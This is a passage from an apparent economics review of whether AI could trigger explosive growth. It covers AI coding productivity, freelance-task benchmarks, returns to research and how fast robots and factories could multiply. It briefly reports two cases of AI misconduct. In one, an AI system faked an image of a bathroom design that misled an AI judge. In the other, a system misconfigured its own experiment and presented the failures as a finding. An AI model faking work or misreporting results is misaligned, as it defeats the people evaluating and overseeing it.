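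The answer also depends on the kind of capital. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, finds that in Europe, computing and communications equipment and intellectual property together substitute for labour, with an elasticity above 1, while traditional capital complements labour. Jones and Tonetti take the falling share of American income that goes to computers as a sign of poor substitution. Both findings could hold, because Jerbashian also found, in a 2024 draft covering nine countries, that computing equipment and intellectual property complement each other. As hardware gets cheaper, spending could shift from computers to software, so that the share of computers falls while the two together still replace workers.

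### Why new methods matter

Firms can use more machines by doing more of the tasks that machines already perform, or by giving machines tasks that people used to perform. The elasticity of substitution between tasks covers only the first, so Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks.

The second way takes time, because someone has to invent the method. Farmers have always had to till the soil, but they have done it by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite. A study that covers a few years will miss most changes like this.

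Suppose machines do half of all tasks, the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and wages double relative to the cost of machines. If the division of tasks stays the same, firms use about 41 percent more machines per worker. If the higher wages also lead engineers to invent methods that raise the machines' share of tasks to 60 percent, firms use 112 percent more machines per worker than they did originally. The measured elasticity between machines and workers is 0.5 in the short run and about 1.1 in the long run, although the tasks are no easier to substitute for one another.

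Controlling for technical change can therefore remove part of the long-run response to prices. But even a perfect long-run estimate would reflect past inventions, made when people could choose the easiest tasks to automate. It wouldn't show whether machines can take over the remaining tasks.

### More code, but not many more products

Software is a good place to look for weak links, because AI already does much of the coding and the later stages are easy to observe. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

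Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of code changes). They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases. The gains from individual tools also shrank between writing code and releasing software. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741 percent but releases by only 20 percent.

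From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. At that elasticity, if writing code made up half the cost of software, unlimited free code would raise software output by only about 26 percent, as long as people did everything else as before.

They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, with large differences between marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

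This is the most direct evidence for weak links in AI-assisted work, but it isn't from an experiment. Developers who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that matching doesn't account for. A randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in 2025 found that AI agents made experienced developers 19 percent slower. Counting releases also misses improvements within each release, and the data exclude software that companies write for their own use.

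The elasticity of 0.25 also applies to work in which people still check the code. If AI systems learned to review and release software reliably, no human stages would remain, and the elasticity between human and AI work would no longer matter.

### How much paid work AI can complete

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on entire freelance projects, such as product designs, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work, comparing it with what a paid professional delivered. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best rate was 15.8 percent by July 2026.

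It has since risen to 41.3 percent, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The figure comes from the ranking of 10 November, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first and the next system scored 21.3 percent. Some of the progress by July came from a better set-up, including a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work.

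A success rate doesn't show whether the machine is cheaper than a person. Clients had paid a little over $140,000 for the 240 projects, or about $580 each. In July, the Center for AI Safety allowed the best system it tested to spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt had cost that much, each success would have cost about $950. The true figure was lower, because the center chose the limit so that few attempts would reach it. But neither figure includes the cost of finding the good results.

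Finding them still takes people because, as in software, AI has become better at producing work than at checking it. When the center tried an AI judge on new systems, the judge accepted 17.9 percent of one system's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent. That system had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge had to open the underlying 3D model to notice.

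AI systems' success rates didn't fall as the time a professional needed for a task went up, a result that complicates the idea that machines will take over short jobs first and long ones later. The systems finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. The last essential tasks that machines can't do could therefore be short and ordinary.

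The projects are also more self-contained than most jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even high scores on the index wouldn't imply that AI could do a whole digital profession. The index excludes manual work, conversations with clients and projects that run for months.

Researchers at Epoch AI, which also built the GATE model, tested AI on their own jobs and marked its work by the standards they apply to staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two systems met 65 percent of the criteria, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, one system gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of runs produced nothing. The system then presented these failures as an important finding.

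Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because AI could already do it acceptably most of the time. Removing tasks that machines can already do makes progress look slower than it is. Still, none of the newer systems tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard for employees.

Customers may respond to AI by asking for different work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. People may be moving into work that complements AI, or clients may be using AI on projects that would have been large anyway.

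### Robots and irregular places

Physical work is further from full automation. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as experts at intellectual work on a computer. That standard leaves out dealing with the physical world and other people, so it doesn't cover most jobs in full.

Factories are the easiest setting for robots, because parts and movements repeat. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. At that rate, the robot would correctly finish a job of twenty such steps only 44 percent of the time if nobody corrected its mistakes.

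General AI systems are also learning to control robots. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can control robots even in tasks it wasn't trained to do, such as unscrewing a bottle cap and solving a puzzle cube. If the claim holds up, each new physical job might no longer need its own long development project. But these are the developer's own demonstrations, and the tasks are far simpler than repairing the pipes in an old house.

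Robots don't necessarily have to cope with old houses, though. A firm that builds a new factory can put the pipes and cables where a robot can reach them. The jobs that are hardest to automate are often hard because they take place in surroundings designed for people, and an automated economy could build much of its industry differently.

### Which tasks would hold back the loop

A task limits the capital loop only if machines can't multiply without it. To build more robots and data centres, an economy needs mines, chip factories, construction, power, transport and repairs. If people had to do part of the repair work at every site, the supply of repairers would eventually limit the number of machines.

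Teaching is essential to growth today because it trains engineers and electricians. If machines did those jobs, parents might still want human teachers, but factories would no longer depend on them. Nor would factories depend on work that people value because a person does it, such as live music, religious ministry or some kinds of care.

A strong preference for human services could still slow measured growth through Baumol's cost disease, but machines could keep multiplying. Restrepo similarly distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work by whether the work has to expand with the economy.

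The law can turn a preference for human workers into a bottleneck. If a human engineer has to approve every building plan, the number of engineers limits construction, even if software could check the plans better. Reserving a fixed number of court posts for human judges would limit factories' growth only if they needed more rulings as they expanded. Companies can create similar limits by requiring an employee to approve each change to their software so that someone is accountable.

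Lawmakers can remove a legal bottleneck, and the more output it prevents, the more income a country loses by keeping it. Countries that relaxed their rules might also attract factories. Legal limits therefore seem likely to last only where voters value them highly and competing countries keep them too.

### What would settle the question

If firms stopped employing people in an occupation because machines did the whole job for less, including the cost of supervision and correcting mistakes, that would be stronger evidence than any test score. For the capital loop, the equivalent evidence would be a supply chain that ran from mines to finished robots without people, including maintenance of its equipment and power supply, and cost less than one with workers. A chain that ran only with subsidies, or with workers correcting errors remotely, would leave the question open.

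Long before then, economists could measure the human hours that go into each robot or data centre, including hours worked by suppliers. If those hours fell from 1,000 to 100 to 10 and kept falling, machines would be taking over the essential tasks that had still needed people. If the hours stopped falling at 100 while the machines continued to improve, people would probably still be doing something essential.

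Even if AI made no progress on a task for years, that wouldn't prove the task will always need people, because the next invention might automate it. In October 2025, AI failed at more than 97 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and 13 months later it failed at 59 percent. But a task that takes another fifty years to automate would limit growth over the next few decades almost as much as one that is never automated.

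## Would research keep paying off as ideas get harder to find?

Even if machines took over every research task, each improvement might need so much more research than the last that progress slowed. Whether it did would depend on the returns to research, meaning the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

### Counting researchers and ideas

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) sets out the usual way to measure research productivity. Research input is a year's research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Output is the growth rate of whatever the research improves, such as TFP for the whole economy or the number of transistors on a chip. Research productivity is that growth rate divided by the number of researchers.

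In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while total factor productivity growth has roughly halved, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling eventually needed 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell slightly faster each year in chips than in the economy as a whole.

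Research on chips has much higher returns than research outside computing because chips have improved so much more. In their explosion condition, Davidson and colleagues therefore set the return to research at 5 for hardware but only 0.32 outside computing, where technology doubles once for about every three doublings of research effort.

Part of this gap comes from what each measure counts as output. Engineers can raise the number of transistors a millionfold, but TFP reflects what buyers gain, and a chip with a thousand times as many transistors isn't worth a thousand times as much to them. We can use a value of 5 to judge how much computing a pound will buy, but not to conclude that chip research has enriched people 15 times as effectively as other research.

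### Estimates for AI software

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score falls. Scores themselves are a poor measure because the apparent pace of progress depends on the scale used. Ord points out that chess programs seem to improve linearly because chess ratings are logarithmic, but the same record looks exponential when measured by the odds of winning.

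*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates of returns to research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimate 0.83 for computer chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21 for the latter.

Chess has fixed rules and an obvious winner, so it may be a poor guide to research on general AI systems. Language models are more relevant, but the data on research input are worse. Estimates often use AI companies' total staff, which includes people who do no research. The companies also had more compute for experiments every year, so some of the progress attributed to staff may have come from the added compute. In Tadepalli's calculation, the returns are 1.07 if only staff count as input and 0.8 if experimental compute counts too. Using the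 growth of research and engineering staff across the sector instead, about 23 percent a year, would have put the returns above 4.

Output is no easier to measure than input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list estimates of how fast algorithms have improved in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The table shows the returns to research implied by each estimate if research input triples every year, as they assume.

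| Efficiency gain per year | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (training the largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (training language models, 2012–2023) | 1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

### Just above and just below 1

Suppose machines do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and the first doubling of their efficiency takes a year. If researchers never duplicate one another's work, the research equation gives these results:

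| Returns to research | First ten doublings | Tenth doubling alone | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 years | 4.8 years | Growth fades |
| 1 | 10 years | 1 year | Growth stays steady |
| 1.2 | 6.3 years | 4 months | Efficiency becomes infinite after about 9 years |

With returns of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency adds enough AI research to make the next doubling 11 percent quicker. With returns of 0.8, the added research doesn't make up for ideas getting harder to find, and the next doubling takes 19 percent longer. After three doublings, the two paths are less than a year apart. Present estimates are much too rough to distinguish returns of 1.2, which lead to a singularity, from returns of 0.8, which lead to stagnation.

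### More researchers on the same chips

These calculations treat AI progress as one quantity. Tadepalli separates it into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. He holds the number of people and chips fixed and assumes that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.61.

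A laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers can do at most 2,000 researchers' worth of work. Automating more tasks doesn't raise that limit, because each new task takes compute away from the others. If better software lets the same chips run 2,000 AI researchers, and then 4,000, research can keep expanding. Rising efficiency therefore plays the same role in AI research as population growth does in Jones's theory, where a constant number of scientists can't sustain growth. But efficiency alone isn't enough either, because the tasks that only people can do would eventually hold back the rest.

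An explosion driven by software needs returns above 1 for progress in both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. When he varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both values exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of cases.

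The capability figure is weaker than it looks. It is based on the length of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. To convert it into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that machines take over short tasks before long ones and estimates how working hours divide between the two. By his estimate, each doubling gives machines about 60 percent of the work that people still do.

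That estimate is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If he had included all tasks longer than one hour, the returns for capability would have been about 1.4. The assumption that length determines difficulty is also doubtful, since AI's success on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer.

### Do experiments need more chips?

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments. An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train a model to test it, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10 percent.

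*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute. The estimate is 2.58 when all research compute is counted, which means extra researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. But it falls to about zero when only experiments at the scale of the largest models are counted, which means extra researchers would add nothing without more chips.

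The two measures differ because the largest models keep growing. A company with ten times as much compute can run ten times as many experiments of a given size. But if its models are also ten times as large and it has to test ideas at full size, it can run no more experiments than before. So the dispute is partly about whether small experiments are a reliable guide to large models. If they are, a million AI researchers could make a lot of progress with a fixed number of chips, but otherwise most of them would be waiting for chips to become available.

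Better algorithms may also need larger models to be useful. Tadepalli cites work in which Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a 2.6-fold gain came from changes that help more as models get larger. If that pattern holds, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of useful discoveries.

Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found algorithms suited to larger models because they expected to have more compute every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different improvements. Past data can't settle this because the leading laboratories have kept expanding. If experiments do need more chips, AI research would speed up only as fast as the economy could supply it with hardware, so the research loop couldn't get far ahead of the capital loop.

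### How long each round takes

Even high returns can't produce a singularity unless the time for one round of the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the first round takes six months and each later round takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into five years. But if training and testing a new system always takes at least a month, the shortening stops after 17 rounds, or about four years. There is then no singularity, but if each round doubles efficiency, efficiency still grows at a steady exponential rate of about 4,000-fold a year.

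Ord thinks it plausible that growth will speed up as machines replace people in the feedback loop, continue at a fast and steady rate, and then level off near some limit. Some rounds of improvement are very short, since an AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. He expects the quick kinds of improvement to run out soon unless the slow ones advance too.

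He also argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because returns can change later. Returns above 1 are some evidence for an explosion, but only if they stay above 1. This applies to every estimate in this section, because they all extrapolate from a short record using a formula that holds returns constant.

### Is the loop sustaining itself yet?

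Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On past trends, algorithms have to become about 15 percent more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. If the returns to research are 1, a 15 percent gain in efficiency takes 15 percent more research. In that case, the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

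Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at no more than about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 percent a point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the effect. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4 percent a point.

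This verdict depends heavily on the assumption that returns are 1. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, the threshold would be about 8 percent, and the engineers' estimate would be just enough. The 9 percent is also an average, and the effect has probably been growing. In a July 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, two of the paper's co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

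For its index of AI-led research, Anthropic divided its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each one. It reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, although Claude models also made the ratings. Leading that much of the work needn't speed up research much. If the 26 percent took no time and people did everything else as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast.

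Other company figures have similar limits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But the GitHub data showed that much more code can lead to only a few more finished products. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. Staff surveys are no more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

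The pace of progress is a more direct measure. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace, but that finding may be out of date. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment dated 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

Even a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Staff at leading AI companies has been growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Some of the faster progress may come from that growth, and AI may have given research a large one-time boost. Still, if METR is right, AI progress is already much faster than the trends behind most of these estimates.

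### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would need fast growth to continue for a long time, and that diminishing returns make this unlikely. He cites the history of chips as evidence, reasoning that if it takes 18 times as many researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, each step should also get harder for a machine that improves itself. He adds that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in what computers can do.

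The reply to Thorstad is that harder steps don't stop the loop if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. In the history of chips, the example Thorstad relies on, the extra researchers had to be people, and 18 times as many of them produced a millionfold increase in computing power. If that computing power could have done the research itself, the supply of researchers would have grown far faster than the need for them. The example therefore shows steeply rising difficulty together with returns well above 1.

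His other point is harder to assess because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. As with chess ratings, progress that looks modest on one scale can look exponential on another. The loop depends on how much extra research the improvement makes possible, which none of the usual test scores measure.

The reply is weaker for software, where returns may be below 1. It also assumes that returns don't fall, but they could fall quickly once researchers have found the easiest improvements. For example, researchers can remove duplicated text from training data only once, and a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Thorstad's argument shifts the burden of proof to those who expect returns to stay high through many more doublings, though it doesn't rule out an explosion.

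### Measurements that would help

Tadepalli considers the most valuable number to be the rate at which the compute needed for a fixed task is falling in the newest AI systems. In his simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other inputs together. The rate would have to come with a record of what the improvement cost. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AIs as researchers, and Ord suggests that companies report their generation times.

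A company could address the dispute over compute by giving its teams random amounts of staff and chips and comparing their progress. Since this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying research managers instead, asking how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost as much as doubling both, compute wouldn't be much of a bottleneck.

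The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be progress that kept speeding up at a laboratory whose staff and chips had stopped growing. No leading laboratory is likely to halt that growth voluntarily, so researchers will probably have to subtract the effect of growing inputs from total progress, which requires data that companies mostly keep private. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic was incomplete. Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions on it.

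## How fast could factories, chips and power plants multiply, and where would they stop?

Better software can spread without new factories, but making more robots, chips and power plants requires them. The speed of the capital loop therefore depends on its doubling time, which is how long a set of machines takes to build a second set, including the mines, factories and power plants that supply them.

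### What sets the doubling time

Suppose a set of machines makes new machines worth as much as itself each year, and none wear out. If the new machines started work at once, the stock would double in about eight months, because they would help to build the rest. But construction takes time, so the economy pays for the machines that start work today out of the smaller output of a year or two ago. The growth rate g then solves

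g = output per unit of capital × share reinvested × e^(−g × construction time)

The table gives the doubling time in years when output per unit of capital is 1.

| Construction time | All output reinvested | Half reinvested | A fifth reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

Construction delays matter most to an economy that reinvests all its output. An economy that reinvests a fifth of its output already grows slowly, so a two-year delay makes its doubling time only about a third longer.

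In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate the doubling time of robots in two ways, assuming that AI can direct physical work as well as the best human managers. Their preferred method calculates how long a dollar's worth of factories and equipment takes to add a dollar of value, and gives a doubling time of about a year or less.

The other method starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive would earn six times that, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. That estimate is too optimistic, because robots that multiplied so quickly would soon need new factories. A factory that lasts ten years adds only a little to the price of each robot, but one that had to pay for itself within a year would add ten times as much. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely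 expensive. For these reasons, Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about one year, because AI would replace the designers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

In a reply to a reader, Davidson acknowledged that the analysis assumes people reinvest all output. If they kept reinvesting about a fifth, as they do now, doubling would take five times as long.

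*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gets a similar figure from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. It calculates how fast 402 American industries could expand together if robots did all the work using 2017 production methods. Output would double about every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months.

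Binder also calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. The whole economy takes far longer to double because robots are only a small part of what has to be copied. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, his estimate of the growth rate would hardly change.

Binder's one-year figure applies to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, materials and energy. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and it has few of the machine tools that robot factories would need. His model of the transition is a better guide to how the loop would begin. In it, total production takes several years to double, while electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

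Later doublings might be much faster. Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, and Davidson and Hadshar see room for about a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have ever built. If robots kept getting cheaper as they multiplied, the doubling time would fall to a few days on their cautious assumptions, a few hours on their middle ones, and less than a second on their most aggressive ones. The last result is absurd for anything that has to move materials around, which suggests that the method isn't much use for predicting such a distant future. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that factories and infrastructure may improve more slowly than robots.

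The growth of living things is some evidence that industry could multiply quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that duckweed can double its mass in under 48 hours. But duckweed copies only itself, whereas an industrial economy also has to copy its mines and chip plants.

### From thousands of robots to millions

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, covers the first few years, when people would still run the factories. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Output of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, was about 570,000 and was doubling only every eight years.

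Wars show how quickly production can respond to sudden demand. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with huge government funding.

The scarcest parts for humanoid robots are reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. If robot makers bought the world's entire supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. The other constraint is factories, which take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months.

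If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Making ten million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, but only about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

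80,000 Hours suggests a much higher figure: the world's car factories, if converted, could make 100 million to a billion robots a year. But 100 million humanoids would need about 600 million planetary reducers, one of the scarce types, and manufacturers now make about 3 million a year. Car plants might be able to assemble that many robots long before suppliers could provide the parts.

Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots a year would replace them slowly. At that rate, building a billion robots would take a century, but it would take about seven years if annual output started there and doubled every year. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up robot production after the first few waves, but their forecast mostly leaves this effect out. It therefore covers the period before that speed-up, while Binder's one-year doubling applies to a much later stage.

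### Why money can't buy everything at once

A company with unlimited money can outbid others for scarce equipment, but the total supply won't rise until the suppliers expand. Chip plants need clean rooms and specialised machines, some of which come from a single supplier that depends on specialists of its own. Each of these firms also has to believe that demand will last before it expands. American armaments production collapsed when the war ended, and a firm that doubles its capacity during a boom risks a similar collapse.

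Mines take even longer to open. Exploration and feasibility studies normally take more than ten years, followed by almost two years of planning and permits and about two and a half years of construction. A three-year construction time wouldn't by itself prevent robots from doubling every year, because they could build seven new mines for each existing one and so have eight times as many after three years. Mining is only about 1 percent of output in Binder's tables, so the economy could spare the resources. The search for deposits would be a bigger obstacle if it still took a decade, because miners would need to plan for an economy thousands of times larger. At first they would have to rely on known deposits that are too expensive to mine at today's prices.

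Permits also delay factories, power lines and data centres. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow permitting would become very costly, and that a country that waived permit requirements and grew as fast as possible would soon have most of the world's industry. This assumes the country could get the machines, but its factories may still depend on foreign chip equipment or minerals.

A finished data centre can't run until it has a power supply. Connecting a large site may require reinforcing the grid and building a substation, and other applicants may be ahead in the queue. A company can install its own generators, but it has to wait for them too.

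A solar panel takes one to four years to generate as much energy as was used to make it. By the formula above, even if all the energy went into making more panels, the stock would take between eight months and almost three years to double. Robots and factories would need energy too, so a reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory would take years to copy itself. Another reader replied that no law of physics fixes how much energy it takes to make a panel. Both can be right, since the first was describing present technology and the second what might replace it. Binder also estimates that, at today's production costs, an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

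### What is scarce now

Investment in AI is already growing at a pace similar to these forecasts. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a Financial Times count of $207 billion. The companies expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), so their spending is doubling about every 14 months.

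The amount of equipment has grown less than these figures suggest, because prices have risen. In April, Microsoft said higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion, or 13 percent, of the $190 billion it then planned to spend (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware attributes the higher prices to memory chips.

Microsoft also expected to remain short of capacity throughout 2026. By October it had cut its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Physical supply is therefore what limits Microsoft now. Rising memory prices show that memory is scarce, but the delay doesn't show which shortage is worst, because a data centre might equally be late for lack of builders or a grid connection.

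Electricity could become a wider constraint if the boom continues. 80,000 Hours puts AI data centres' share of electricity use at about 1 percent. If the data centres' use doubled every year while total generation doubled every four years, as it does at first in Binder's transition, their share would pass 20 percent within six years and reach 100 percent within nine. More efficient chips could delay this, but not forever if computing kept growing faster than the power supply.

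So far, AI companies have expanded by buying a growing share of what the rest of the economy produces. The four companies' planned spending is about 0.6 percent of world output. If it kept doubling every 14 months while the world economy grew at its usual pace, it would equal all the world's investment in under seven years. It could keep up that pace only if it also made the rest of the economy grow much faster. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for 2027. If that covers the same four companies, spending would rise by about 60 percent, more slowly than this year.

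### When one input can't grow

A limit on how quickly an input can grow may prevent growth from accelerating at all. If electricity supply could never grow by more than 3 percent a year and nothing could replace it, output would soon grow at about that rate no matter how many robots the economy built. A limit on the total amount of an input still leaves room for growth to accelerate before output nears the ceiling.

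Land is the standard example of an input whose total amount is fixed. Suppose machines do all the work and earn 90 percent of income, and land earns the rest:

Y = K^0.9 × T^0.1

Even without better technology, a fixed factor with a 10 percent share of output slows the capital loop only very gradually. If that factor is land and machines have the other 90 percent, doubling the machines multiplies output by 1.87 instead of 2, because each machine has less land to work with. Output per machine falls by about 7 percent with each doubling. After ten doublings, the economy has about a thousand times as many machines, and each produces half as much as at the start. If the machines didn't wear out, an economy that once doubled every year would then take two years to double.

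A fixed factor such as land also makes little difference to the point at which growth would explode. Under the explosion condition that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues published in 2026, growth accelerates once machines do about 13 percent of the work in every sector. Suppose land takes 10 percent of income, which lowers capital's share from 40 to 30 percent and leaves labour's at 60 percent. A 1 percent increase in the work done in production then raises output by 0.6 percent directly. Reinvestment brings the increase to 0.86 percent (0.6 divided by one minus capital's share, or 0.7), compared with 1 percent without land.

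The contribution of general research falls from 0.53 to 0.46 for the same reason. Software and hardware research still contribute 1 and 5, because the condition assumes that neither needs land. The sum for full automation falls from 7.53 to 7.31, and the threshold rises only from 13.3 to 13.7 percent. Land would matter more if the returns to hardware research were lower, or if chip production depended on a mineral with no substitute.

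Both calculations assume that land's share of income stays at 10 percent. Even if the share rose and output eventually hit a ceiling, an economy could cross the threshold for an explosion long before then.

Minerals are less clearly a limit on growth than land, because better methods and higher prices can increase the supply. Binder expects only oil to run seriously short, once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, though their effect on the climate would limit their use.

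### Energy and heat

The world uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power, and about 175,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew in proportion to output, the economy would reach various energy limits after the following times.

| Energy ceiling | Doublings from today | Years at 3 percent growth | Years at 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth | 9 | 210 | 23 |
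| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 13 | 310 | 35 |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,030 | 117 |

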